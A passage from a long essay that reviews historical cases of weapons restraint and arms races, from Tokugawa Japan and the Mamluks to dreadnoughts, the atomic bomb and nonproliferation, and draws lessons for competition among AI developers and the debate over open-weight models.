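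*A Giant Step Back*, a 1979 review in Dartmouth Alumni Magazine published when Perrin's book came out, questioned whether an episode from a long peace in a closed, feudal country could prove that technology is controllable. That doubt seems right. Japan's lords did hold back for generations, but under an overlord who held their families hostage. The case is good evidence that a strong government can control guns at home, but almost no evidence that independent rivals can agree to control them.

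After Perry's ships ended Japan's isolation, the lords' restraint collapsed within about fifteen years. The shogunate was too weak to rearm by itself and had to let the domains arm too. Chōshū, a hostile domain in the west, bought about 7,000 foreign rifles and muskets in 1865 and beat the shogunate's army the next year. The shogunate fell soon afterwards. Enomoto traces modern Japan's strict gun laws to the American-led occupation rather than to this period. Under the occupation, the authorities had collected more than 800,000 firearms by the end of March 1946.

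### The Mamluks, who were supposed to have refused

The other side's favourite example is the Mamluks, who ruled Egypt and Syria from 1250 to 1517. Their elite were cavalrymen whom earlier Mamluks had bought as slaves, mostly from north of the Black Sea and the Caucasus, and trained for years to fight on horseback. Ayalon (1956) argued in his classic study, *Gunpowder and Firearms in the Mamluk Kingdom*, that these horsemen thought guns beneath them. The Ottomans gave guns to their infantry, the Janissaries. They beat the Mamluks in northern Syria in August 1516, where Sultan al-Ghawrī died, and again outside Cairo in January 1517. On this account, the Mamluks lost their empire because their elite were too proud to fight with guns.

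The cavalry's contempt was real. In 1497 a corps of black slaves armed with guns helped a young sultan survive two revolts. The next February the sultan gave their commander, Faraj Allah, the right to wear the clothes of the cavalry elite and to marry a Circassian slave girl. The cavalrymen killed Faraj Allah and about fifty of his five hundred men, and the sultan then promised to disband the corps.

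Later rulers armed such men anyway. The Mamluks had used cannon since the middle of the fourteenth century, and in 1490 they sent men with handguns to fight the Ottomans, after meeting Janissary gunners in a war that had begun in 1485. Al-Ghawrī sent five hundred black slaves with guns to Arabia in 1503, raised another corps of gunners, and in 1516 ordered two hundred cannon to Alexandria. His best cavalry kept their bows, but this proves little, because nobody could load a gun of that period on horseback. For such reasons, historians including Robert Irwin have rejected Ayalon's explanation. The essay *Mounted Archery and Firearms* adds that Ayalon credited the Ottoman victory mainly to guns without examining how guns or bows worked. As on the Texas frontier, an archer could shoot much faster than a man with a single-shot gun, but the gun was more powerful against armour and took about a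 week to learn, whereas archery took years.

Al-Ghawrī was also short of materials. In 1509 his architect sent him stones from Aqaba that were supposed to contain copper, but they contained hardly any. Venice gave him less help with artillery than he had hoped for. From 1507 he got wood and copper from the Ottomans, who were helping him fight the Portuguese at sea. They were his main supplier of war materials, and nine years later they destroyed his state.

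The Ottomans also had a better way of using guns, which they had copied from the Hungarians in the 1440s. They chained wagons together in the middle of the battle line, mounted cannon on them and put the Janissaries behind them, so that gunners could reload safely. The cavalry on the wings then tried to drive the enemy on to the wagons. The last Mamluk sultan, Ṭūmān Bāy, brought up a hundred wagons for the battle outside Cairo, but lost.

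The Safavids of Iran met the same formation in 1514 and also lost badly. They retreated to the Iranian plateau and left the land behind them bare, which kept the Ottomans away. Then they built their own wagon fort and used it to beat the Uzbeks in 1528. The Safavids adopted no faster than the Mamluks, but they had somewhere to go while they learned. A governor's desertion during the battle of 1516 also weakened the Mamluks. Their fall is evidence that a state can adopt a weapon and still lose, because it has too few of them or has not yet learned to use them, but it is poor evidence about what happens to people who refuse.

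### The church's ban on the crossbow

In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, an assembly of bishops under Pope Innocent II, forbade the use of crossbowmen and archers against Christians, on pain of being cut off from the church. Some historians think the bishops meant to ban dangerous shooting contests. If they meant to ban the use of these weapons in war, they failed, because European rulers went on hiring crossbowmen for more than three hundred years. Richard I of England, who made heavy use of them, died of a crossbow wound in 1199, and Genoese crossbowmen fought for the king of France at Crécy in 1346.

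The bishops could threaten those who broke the ban on crossbows, but they depended on Christian princes to obey it, and those princes paid the crossbowmen. A prince who obeyed alone would have faced his neighbour's crossbows without any of his own. Craftsmen all over Europe could also make the weapon. Guns eventually replaced it in European armies.

### Poison gas and germ weapons

The first modern ban on gas also failed. In a declaration signed at The Hague in 1899, governments promised not to use projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poison gas. In April 1915 German troops near Ypres opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry it, which arguably kept to the declaration's wording because the gas was not released from projectiles. The British used gas that September. This is one of the quickest recorded cases of compelled adoption, though both sides could also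 protect themselves with gas masks. The usual estimate is that gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the war, roughly one in a hundred of the military dead, and injured around a million more.

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments promised not to use chemical or bacteriological weapons in war. They could still make and store them, and many reserved the right to use them if an enemy used them first. Italy broke the promise in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. Japan, which had signed but not ratified, used gas and biological weapons in China. Egypt used gas in Yemen in the 1960s, and Iraq used it in the 1980s against Iran and against its own Kurdish population.

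The armies fighting in Europe in the Second World War had large stocks of poison gas but did not use them on the battlefield. One explanation is that gas is not very useful, because masks protect a prepared army, the wind may change, and contaminated ground slows an advance. This probably explains much about armies that rely on speed, but it doesn't explain why Iraq found gas worth using against Iranian infantry.

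Another explanation is fear of reprisal. In 1943 President Roosevelt announced that the United States would not use gas first but would retaliate if an enemy did. Germany had nerve agents, which the Allies lacked, but Hitler's advisers apparently believed that the Allies had them too. The violations fit this explanation well. Ethiopia, China, the Yemeni royalists and the Kurds could not retaliate in kind, and neither could Iran when the attacks on it began.

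The third explanation is moral. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argued that neither military usefulness nor fear of reprisal is enough to explain the restraint, and that people came to see gas as an illegitimate weapon, partly because governments had already condemned it. Moral objections cannot explain Hitler's restraint on the battlefield, since his regime gassed well over a million people in its camps. But they may explain why Roosevelt reportedly turned down proposals to use gas against Japanese garrisons on Pacific islands, when Japan had little ability to retaliate against the United States. Fear of reprisal seems the strongest explanation overall, with the taboo making leaders more willing to hold back. The three explanations usually predict the same behaviour, so it is hard to be more exact.

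Biological weapons are a different test because the United States gave them up before there was a treaty, when President Nixon ended its programme in 1969. The weapons were unpredictable, and the country had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Advisers such as the biologist Matthew Meselson also warned that germ weapons were a cheap way to kill on a huge scale, so developing them would mostly help poorer states and groups. Their potential as an equaliser was therefore a reason for a strong country not to develop them.

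The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 went further than the Geneva Protocol and banned making and keeping the weapons, but it set up no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly enlarged its programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, but in 1992 President Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible. The United States did not go back to making germ weapons in response to the cheating. American officials suspected it but were not sure of its scale, and they had other ways to deter an attack.

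The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993, bans making, keeping and using chemical weapons. Members declare their stocks and factories, inspectors check them, and the owners destroy the weapons. By July 2023 members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013 under threat of American attack, handed over about 1,300 tonnes and kept some back. International investigators blamed its government for a sarin attack in 2017. Britain holds Russia responsible for poisoning a former spy with a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018. Russia denies involvement.

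The record on chemical weapons is mixed. Any industrial country could make them, but not all have, even though rivals have used them. Iran comes closest to a case of one adopter forcing another. After years of Iraqi gas attacks, it built its own chemical weapons capability, then gave it up and joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

### Money, organisation and the choice to do something else

Most countries that go without a weapon do so because they could not use it well, not out of restraint. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (Horowitz, 2010) explains the spread of military innovations with *adoption-capacity theory*, which holds that spread depends mainly on how much money an innovation takes and how much an armed force has to change to use it. The money pays for buying or building the equipment, which costs less where civilians also use the technology. The organisational change covers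 recruitment, training and doctrine, and Horowitz expects it to be hardest for older forces with narrow goals and little habit of experiment.

Let $F$ and $O$ be the money and organisational capital a state has, and $f$ and $o$ the amounts an innovation requires. A state that tries to adopt succeeds if

$$F \geq f \quad \text{and} \quad O \geq o.$$

When $f$ and $o$ are higher, the innovation also spreads more slowly and fewer states try to adopt it. *Book Review*, in the Yale international studies journal YRIS, describes how Horowitz ranks his four cases.

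| Innovation | Money required | Organisational change required | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft carriers | High | High | Few adopt, and the leader keeps its lead for long |
| Nuclear weapons | High | Low | Mostly strengthens states that are already strong |
| Battleships | Medium | Medium | In between |
| Suicide bombing | Low | High | Threatens the strong, but established groups are slow to adopt |

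States also have alternatives to adopting a weapon. Al Jundi's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a summary in a military magazine from the United Arab Emirates, lists countering the weapon, forming alliances and moving towards neutrality.

Aircraft carriers are the clearest example of states choosing alternatives to adopting a weapon. Besides building the ship, a navy must train pilots to land on a short moving deck, teach its crew to launch and recover aircraft quickly, and protect the carrier with escorts and submarines. The United States had worked all this out by the end of the Second World War, and everyone could see that it mattered. Horowitz, as quoted in Strategic Studies Quarterly's *The Diffusion of Military Power*, writes that these demands led more naval powers than in the past to drop out, side with the Americans or find some other way to counter them. Most countries have preferred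 to counter carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles.

The Soviet navy had the money, engineers and motive to build carriers, but it relied mainly on submarines and missiles and did not finish a carrier for conventional jets until around the end of the Cold War. Weapons that counter carriers are also much cheaper. YRIS puts a Swedish Gotland-class submarine, with a crew of 25, at about $100 million. The newest American carrier cost around $13 billion, as much as 130 of those submarines. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina's only carrier went home and stayed there after a British submarine sank the Argentine cruiser *General Belgrano*. Countries without carriers have thus made other countries' carriers much less useful near their own coasts. They still cannot send air power across an ocean, so countering a weapon works better for defence than for matching everything its owner can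 do.

YRIS objects that Horowitz sets the bar for adopting carriers too high, so that France, with its smaller *Charles de Gaulle*, counts as a failure. It also warns that his reasoning may be circular. He defines organisational capital so loosely that one could infer from a successful adoption that a state had enough of it, in which case the condition $O \geq o$ can never be wrong. A state's capacity also depends partly on how threatened it feels, because a frightened government can find far more money than a relaxed one. States spend anywhere from 1 to 10 percent of national income on their armed forces, and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite its poverty.

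Horowitz's statistics on suicide bombing have a related problem. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, he argues that the tactic required such large organisational changes that old and successful groups, such as the Provisional IRA in Northern Ireland and ETA in the Basque Country, did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did. He tested this on 233 terrorist groups, using age as a sign of rigidity. Gilli and Gilli (2015), in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, point out that he counted each group's age up to 2006, even if the group no longer existed by then. A group that began in 1983 and lasted one year therefore counts as 23 years old. Of the 41 groups that adopted suicide bombing, 18 began after the attacks of September 2001, and some of these may have formed to carry out suicide bombings.

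More importantly, the test assumes that every group that did not adopt suicide bombing was unable to. Gilli and Gilli added a measure of the incentive to adopt, the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army, reasoning that suicide attacks are more tempting against a well-protected enemy. In seven of their nine statistical models, a group's age then had no significant effect at the usual 5 percent level. Horowitz replied that most suicide bombers attack fixed targets such as police stations, so armoured vehicles are a poor measure. His objection is reasonable, but his own test still cannot show whether the IRA was unable to organise suicide bombing or never wanted to. This is less of a problem for carriers, because the Soviet Union's long effort shows that it wanted something like them.

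### How much old cases count

One objection to the examples of Japan and the Mamluks is that isolated or premodern societies tell us little about today. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner gave a version of this objection. He thought chance played a larger part in the path of technology in ancient China or Rome than in nineteenth-century America, where market competition pushed everyone in similar directions. On this view, modern rivals are much less able to refuse a new weapon.

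Matthijs Maas, a researcher on the governance of AI, has spent several years collecting cases that count against the claim that one adopter forces the rest. *Paths Untaken* (2022) covers technologies that people could have pursued but did not. He has since collected examples of premodern societies whose technology took a surprising course, and in *No True Scotland*, from his newsletter criticalmaas, he responds to people who dismiss such cases. His examples include Cahokia, a city near the Mississippi whose large and complex society had no writing, and the stick charts that Pacific navigators used as memory aids.

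Maas concedes that recent societies more like ours have more to teach, but he thinks that people who dismiss other societies often argue in a circle. If only societies that developed certain technologies count as technological civilisations, then all such civilisations developed them by definition. Counting only societies that were heading towards the industrial revolution does not help either, because historians disagree about whether coal, population, printing or something else made it possible. He adds that an old society can be a better place to study a technology if it changed slowly, because the technology's effects had time to appear before the next invention.

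These are good reasons to consider the old cases, and Maas says that how much weight to give them is a separate matter. Most deserve little weight as evidence on whether one adopter forces the rest to follow. As far as anyone knows, Cahokia had no neighbour that could use writing to conquer it, so its people did not face the pressure that Ngāpuhi's rivals felt. Such societies show that technology can develop in many ways when no rival is forcing them to keep up.

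Modern cases avoid this objection, although the weapons involved are often minor ones. In 1995 governments agreed to ban lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, before any army had made much use of them. That autumn the United States cancelled its own rifle-mounted laser. The signatories included serious rivals, and there is little sign that any has since felt forced to bring the weapon back. But they kept their lasers for measuring distances and guiding bombs, which were much more useful to them.

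## Battleships and atomic bombs

Governments gave up blinding lasers easily because their armies had little use for them. Battleships and atomic bombs are a harder test of restraint because governments believed they could decide a war. Competition over these weapons was also more like the competition between AI developers than the trade in revolvers and muskets was, because the main rivals had to build the weapons themselves.

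### What HMS Dreadnought changed

Around 1900 a typical battleship had four 12-inch guns and various smaller ones, which made it difficult to direct the ship's fire. Its steam engines could not run at full speed for long without risking a breakdown. In December 1906 the Royal Navy completed HMS *Dreadnought*, which had ten 12-inch guns, no middle-sized ones, and turbine engines that could sustain almost 21 knots. It could fire eight heavy guns to one side, while other battleships of the time could fire four (Abbatiello 2016, *Dreadnought, HMS*). People came to call battleships of this type dreadnoughts. A faster version with thinner armour was called a battlecruiser.

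The new ship threatened Britain's own lead. Between 1899 and 1905 Britain had completed 27 battleships and Germany 14, according to Hansard (1912), the official record of Parliament. Those older ships now counted for much less, and Britain had one ship of the new type while Germany had none.

A simple formula shows the effect. Suppose one dreadnought is worth $w$ older battleships. If Britain has $B$ older ships and $b$ dreadnoughts, and Germany has $G$ and $g$, then Britain's strength relative to Germany's is

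$$\frac{B + wb}{G + wg}.$$

According to Hansard, the Admiralty forecast in 1909 that by April 1912 Britain would have 26 older battleships to Germany's 18, and 16 dreadnoughts to Germany's 13. On those numbers, Britain would be 1.35 times as strong as Germany if a dreadnought is worth one older ship, 1.30 times if it is worth three, and 1.23 times if the older ships are worthless. The more a dreadnought was worth relative to an older ship, the smaller Britain's lead would be, unless Britain could build dreadnoughts much faster than Germany.

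Britain may not have had much choice about building dreadnoughts. American, Italian and Japanese designers were already planning ships with only big guns, and Admiral Sir John Fisher, the head of the Royal Navy, wanted Britain to build one first. *Universal Peace*, a report in the Papers Past archive of New Zealand newspapers, quotes David Lloyd George, then Britain's finance minister, telling a peace congress in July 1908, "We started it". He said Britain had not needed dreadnoughts because nobody else was building them. He was not quite right, since Japan had begun a similar ship months before Britain did. But Japan ran short of 12-inch guns and fitted smaller ones, and the first American dreadnoughts were not ready until 1910. Fisher probably brought the new type forward by about three years.

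Fisher may not have wanted a new race in battleships. Ross, in *HMS Dreadnought (1906)*, argues that Fisher expected submarines and fast armoured cruisers to make battleships obsolete, and that the *Dreadnought* was close to a side project. The naval budget for 1905–06 provided for one battleship and four of the cruisers. Ross argues that the navy as an institution held on to the battleship, and that the usual explanation, fear of Germany, is mistaken. 1914-1918-Online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015) gives this some support, reporting that British planners worried more about France and Russia than about Germany until well after 1906.

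Germany had begun its own build-up before the *Dreadnought* existed. Laws of 1898 and 1900 set out a fleet two-thirds the size of Britain's, which Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz thought would force Britain to treat Germany as an equal. Fisher's ship made this existing challenge look more promising, and Tirpitz obtained three large ships a year in 1906 and four a year in 1908. By moving first, Britain also forced Germany to widen the canal between the Baltic and the North Sea so that its new battleships could use it. The work finished only weeks before the war.

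### The race in numbers

The table counts dreadnoughts and battlecruisers in service. The figures up to 1911 come from dates the government gave Parliament, as recorded in Hansard (1912). The 1912 row is based on the ships' commissioning dates, the 1913 row comes from *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship, 1906 to 1914*, and the last row comes from Abbatiello.

| End of | Britain | Germany | British lead |
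|---|---|---|---|
| 1906 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1907 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1908 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 1909 | 7 | 2 | 5 |
| 1910 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 1911 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| 1912 | 22 | 13 | 9 |
| 1913 | 27 | 17 | 10 |
| July 1914 | 29 | 17 | 12 |

Britain's lead grew after 1911 because of a panic in 1909. A British attaché had reported that Germany was building a battleship ahead of schedule. In fact, a shipyard in Danzig had asked for an early contract to avoid laying off workers. Ministers warned of a secret acceleration, and the opposition demanded eight new dreadnoughts at once. The government had meant to order four, but it ordered all eight by January 1910.

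The German fleet fell well short of British forecasts. The Admiralty expected Germany to have 13 dreadnoughts in April 1912, and an MP recalled the First Lord of the Admiralty saying 17, though the minister disputed this (Hansard, 1910). In July 1910 Germany replied that it would have 11 by April 1912 and 17 by the end of 1913, rather than the 21 the prime minister had claimed, according to Papers Past's *Mad Competition*. Germany's figure for 1913 was exactly right, but its figure for 1912 was too high. At the end of February 1912 it had nine dreadnoughts and Britain had 15. Britain's lead in dreadnoughts was by then proportionally larger than its lead in older ships, because it had spent heavily to answer a threat it had overestimated.

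Germany could not keep up. Its parliament resisted new taxes, and critics argued that the army should come first. In 1912 the British war minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to discuss a limit. Germany would have accepted British superiority in return for a promise of neutrality, but Britain saw little reason to make concessions for a lead it already had, and Tirpitz blocked any deal that meant fewer ships. From then on Germany gave priority to its army. When war came, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction and Germany had 26. 1914-1918-Online concludes that the race was "decided almost as soon as it started", and notes that many historians of the Royal Navy now doubt that the race dominated British policy.

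Other countries followed at very different speeds. *Rise of the Dreadnought Battleship* counts 90 dreadnoughts that eight leading navies had completed or nearly completed by August 1914, 58 of them British or German. France completed six battleships of the earlier type in 1911 and got its first dreadnought only in 1913. It had settled its colonial quarrels with Britain in 1904 and no longer needed to match the British fleet. Turkey tried to buy two dreadnoughts from British shipyards, but Britain seized both when the war began. Most small countries had none and relied on mines, torpedo boats and coastal guns. Germany did Britain far more damage with submarines than with its expensive battleships.

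### The Washington limits

After the First World War the United States, Britain and Japan began another battleship race. In November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened a conference in Washington by naming ships that each country should scrap. The treaty that followed in February 1922 allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It stopped nearly all new construction for ten years and limited any later battleship to 35,000 tons.

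The agreement succeeded where Haldane's talks had failed partly because all the governments wanted to save money. Japan was spending nearly half its national budget on its armed forces. American codebreakers were also reading Japan's telegrams, so Hughes knew the lowest ratio Tokyo would accept. Battleships suited a treaty, too, because building one took years and a large shipyard, and foreigners could easily see it. Under these conditions, when two rivals play the game every year, the threat of retaliation is enough to keep both from adopting.

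The limits held for nearly fifteen years. Navies built heavy cruisers instead, which the treaty restricted in size but not in number, until a second treaty in 1930 limited those as well. In 1934 Japan, which resented its smaller share, gave notice that it would leave, and the limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The treaty is good evidence that rivals can limit a weapon they consider decisive, at least while each prefers the limits to another arms race.

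### A bomb to beat Germany

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium atoms split when neutrons strike them. Refugee physicists in Britain and America soon feared that Germany would use this to make a bomb. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The following spring Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, wrote a memorandum for the British government. They thought that a few pounds of uranium might be enough for a bomb and that no shelter could protect people from it. They argued that a German bomb would force Britain to have one too, because the only answer would be the threat to use it in return, so Britain should start work even if it never meant to attack with one.

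The fear was reasonable, because the German army had a uranium programme. But in 1942 it decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war. Werner Heisenberg and his colleagues kept trying to build a small reactor but never got one to work. The American-led Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, perhaps a thousand times what Germany spent.

In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission called Alsos reached Strasbourg, where Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, one of Heisenberg's colleagues, had left his papers. Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's chief scientist, concluded from them that Germany had no bomb and could not make one soon. Later captures confirmed this, and British intelligence had suspected it for some time. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, kept the mission going, partly to keep German uranium and scientists from the Soviets.

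Work on the bomb did not slow down. American officials had discussed Japanese targets as early as 1943, and in September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed that they might use the bomb against Japan. Officials also worried about justifying to Congress the spending of $2 billion on a weapon that nobody used, and some were already thinking about the Soviet Union. Germany surrendered in May 1945, the first test took place in July, and in August the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

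Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, had joined the project only because he feared a German bomb. When he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up its bomb project, he asked to leave, and he left on Christmas Eve. He seems to have been the only scientist who left for that reason. In a 1985 essay, *Leaving the Bomb Project*, he wrote that his colleagues most often said they stayed out of curiosity about whether the theory was right. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat also remembered Groves saying in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, though he was recalling a dinner conversation from four decades earlier.

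The American government behaved like a player in the two-player game, who adopts no matter what the other side does. Rotblat would have chosen differently, because for him the best outcome was that nobody had the bomb. Fear of a rival started the race, but by the time that fear proved false, the people in charge had other uses for the weapon. An AI developer that says it is racing only because of a rival should therefore be able to say what it would do if the rival stopped.

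### The missile gap

American officials next underestimated the Soviet Union. In July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) thought the Soviets would most likely have an atomic bomb in mid-1953. They tested their first one in August 1949.

American analysts then made the opposite mistake and overestimated the Soviet missile force. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. In August 1958 the analysts estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. They based these figures largely on what Soviet industry could build, because they had little evidence of what it was building. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue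 in his 1960 presidential campaign.

Satellite photographs led American intelligence to cut its estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25 by September 1961. The actual number was about four, while the United States already had several dozen, so the gap was in America's favour. Kennedy's government still expanded its missile force, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built up its own force until, by the early 1970s, it had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States. The mistaken belief in a Soviet lead was only one cause of the American build-up, but it made the arms race that followed easier to justify.

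### Who got the bomb, and how

| Country | First test | How it got the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | Wartime project with British and Canadian help |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | Own industry, spies at Los Alamos, captured German uranium |
| Britain | 1952 | Own plants, after its scientists had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1960 | Own reactors and plutonium |
| China | 1964 | Soviet help until about 1960, then alone |
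| Israel | None declared; probably had the bomb by 1967 | A reactor that France helped build |
| India | 1974 | Plutonium from a reactor that Canada supplied |
| Pakistan | 1998 | Enrichment designs taken from the Netherlands, and Chinese help |
| North Korea | 2006 | Its own reactor, later enrichment technology from Pakistan |

Spies sped up the spread of the atomic bomb. The physicist Klaus Fuchs passed details of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, and the first Soviet bomb was close to a copy of the one that destroyed Nagasaki. Historians usually think espionage saved the Soviet Union a year or two. But the plans were of little use without uranium and reactors, and the Soviet Union still had to find the ore and build the plants itself.

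Some of these countries clearly adopted the bomb because a rival had it. The Soviet Union was responding to the United States, India partly to China, and Pakistan to India. Britain's motives were more mixed. In 1946 its foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, insisted that the country must have a bomb with a "bloody Union Jack on top of it", after the Americans had condescended to him. South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour. It secretly built six bombs, then dismantled them around 1990. It is the only country to have made its own nuclear weapons and given them up.

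### Why there are nine and not twenty-five

President Kennedy feared that nuclear weapons would spread much further than they have. Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003) includes his warning that 10, 15 or 20 nations might have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964. By then there were five. In *The President's News Conference* (Kennedy, 1963), he said he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. He thought it possible that a president in the 1970s would face as many as 25. There were six in 1970, counting Israel, and seven in 1975, counting India, and there are nine today.

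Orwell's guess of three or four was closer than Kennedy's 25, but Kennedy was warning of what might happen "unless we are successful" in negotiating limits on testing. That August the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground, and more agreements followed. His warning may have helped to prevent the spread he feared, so the small number of nuclear states does not show that his fear was unreasonable.

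The material for a nuclear bomb is hard to make. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent of the isotope a bomb needs, and bomb-makers usually want about 90 percent. Raising the share takes thousands of delicate machines. Making plutonium instead takes a reactor and a chemical plant to process its intensely radioactive fuel. Both routes are expensive and hard to hide. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) count this need for heavy industry among the main differences between nuclear weapons and AI, though the largest AI models also need enormous data centres.

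Cost cannot fully explain why most countries have no atomic bomb, because Pakistan and North Korea built one while much richer countries never tried. Scholars usually count around thirty states that at least explored the idea. Many of the rest could rely on an ally's weapons instead. The United States promised to defend Japan, South Korea and its NATO allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Such an alliance gives a threatened country an alternative to building its own bomb, and it is probably the main reason Japan did not build one after China did. But Sweden, which belonged to no alliance and lay close to the Soviet Union, designed a bomb in the 1950s and abandoned the project in the 1960s.

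Inspection made it easier for countries to trust one another. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and agree to let the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Inspectors did not discover Iraq's large secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War, although part of it was at a site they had been visiting. The agency then drew up stricter rules. In 1991 Argentina and Brazil, old rivals that had both been working on enrichment, set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants.

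Finally, strong countries have pressured or attacked weaker ones to keep them from getting the bomb. In the 1970s the United States threatened its alliance with South Korea to make it abandon its nuclear weapons programme, and in 1988 it forced Taiwan to shut down a similar one after a senior Taiwanese scientist defected. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981 and a Syrian one in 2007, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian enrichment plants. This worked against countries that depended on an ally or could not hit back, but was of little use against the Soviet Union or China.

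Most countries faced several of these obstacles at once, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. Together they have kept nuclear weapons, which are widely considered decisive, to nine states for two decades. They have done much less to limit those states' arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian warheads, expired in February 2026.

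## Whether spreading a weapon widely makes people equal or safe

Limiting the atomic bomb to nine states has also concentrated its power in nine governments. Some people who write about AI fear such concentration more than wide ownership, and they want AI to spread as freely as pistols do in the United States. In their version of the equaliser argument, wide ownership brings safety as well as equality, because the many decent owners should keep the few bad ones in check. But a society could get one without the other. If every villager in Overton and Marsh owned a revolver, the villages might well have more equality but also more deaths.

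### The case for arming everyone

Dean's *AI Is A Gun, Not A Nuke*, a short essay published in September 2023 in the conservative online magazine American Thinker, makes both promises, equality and safety. Dean reasons that both sides lose a nuclear war because neither can disable the other's missiles in time, so nuclear weapons are safest with a few rational owners. He argues that guns are different because the best counter to a mass shooter is another person with a gun. He expects tyranny if only the state has guns, and plunder if only criminals do.

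Dean thinks access to intelligence, like access to guns, can make people more equal. The American Constitution guarantees defendants a lawyer because a layman facing a prosecutor is at a great disadvantage, and an AI system could reduce that disadvantage in the same way. He therefore wanted the government to leave open models such as Llama 2 alone, so that the AI available to the public would stay close behind that of large corporations.

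Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, made a similar case without comparing AI to guns. In *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a Wall Street Journal op-ed of 28 July, Zuckerberg (2026) asked who would have access to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person. According to Infobae's *La concentración de la superinteligencia podría deformar la economía y la política* (2026), he wrote that trusting an absolute power to protect people benevolently had never turned out safely. He proposed a balance of power instead.

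A longer essay on 10 August, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, explains how the balance should work. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases even when they were wrong on the merits, but if everyone had one, Zuckerberg expects courts to be fairer than they are now. A single owner of superintelligent hacking software could break into almost any system, but if everyone had it, people would use it to repair their own systems.

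The lawyer is the easier of these examples, because a court has a judge and rules, and the two sides do the same kind of work. But giving both sides the same lawyer may not make them equal. Zuckerberg writes elsewhere in the essay that defenders against crime will have more computing power than criminals, and so will get more intelligence out of the same models. A rich litigant could likewise use more computing power than a poor one.

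That remark about crime also changes the safety argument, because Zuckerberg says society must ensure that those who keep bad actors in check always have "a greater balance of power and resources". He expects people to be safe because the police, the army and the companies that guard networks stay stronger than the people they guard against, not because everyone has equal power. Most peaceful countries handle guns the same way.

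The document with the most signatures, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is narrower. It is a copy of an open letter that 25 companies and organisations, including Meta and Microsoft, signed on 24 July. The signatories concede that a developer loses control of a model once it publishes the weights, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models comparably capable to the advanced AI that attackers use, and that a wide community can find and fix flaws that a single company would miss. They add that relying on a few closed models creates a few points of failure. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reports that Microsoft shepherded the letter, and interprets it as an attempt to prevent government limits on open models.

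Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a later copy of the letter, lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI joined within days, although they sell mostly closed models, while Anthropic stayed out. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had described OpenAI as Anthropic's partner in opposing open models. The same article noted that companies with closed models gain when officials scrutinize open ones, which David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, calls regulatory capture. But Nvidia also gains when thousands of firms buy chips to run open models, so these financial interests don't show which side is right.

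### Wroe's reply and the gun owners' answer

Three days after the op-ed, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a defence think tank, published a reply that took up the gun comparison. Wroe (2026), in *Spreading AI widely is right. Spreading it recklessly is a gamble*, quotes the saying that only a good guy with a gun stops a bad guy with a gun. He says this is fine as a principle about self-defence for people who hold it, but that gun deaths show it does not reduce harm. He then asks readers to imagine giving all 8.3 billion people on Earth "very big guns" in the hope that the good ones outshoot the rest.

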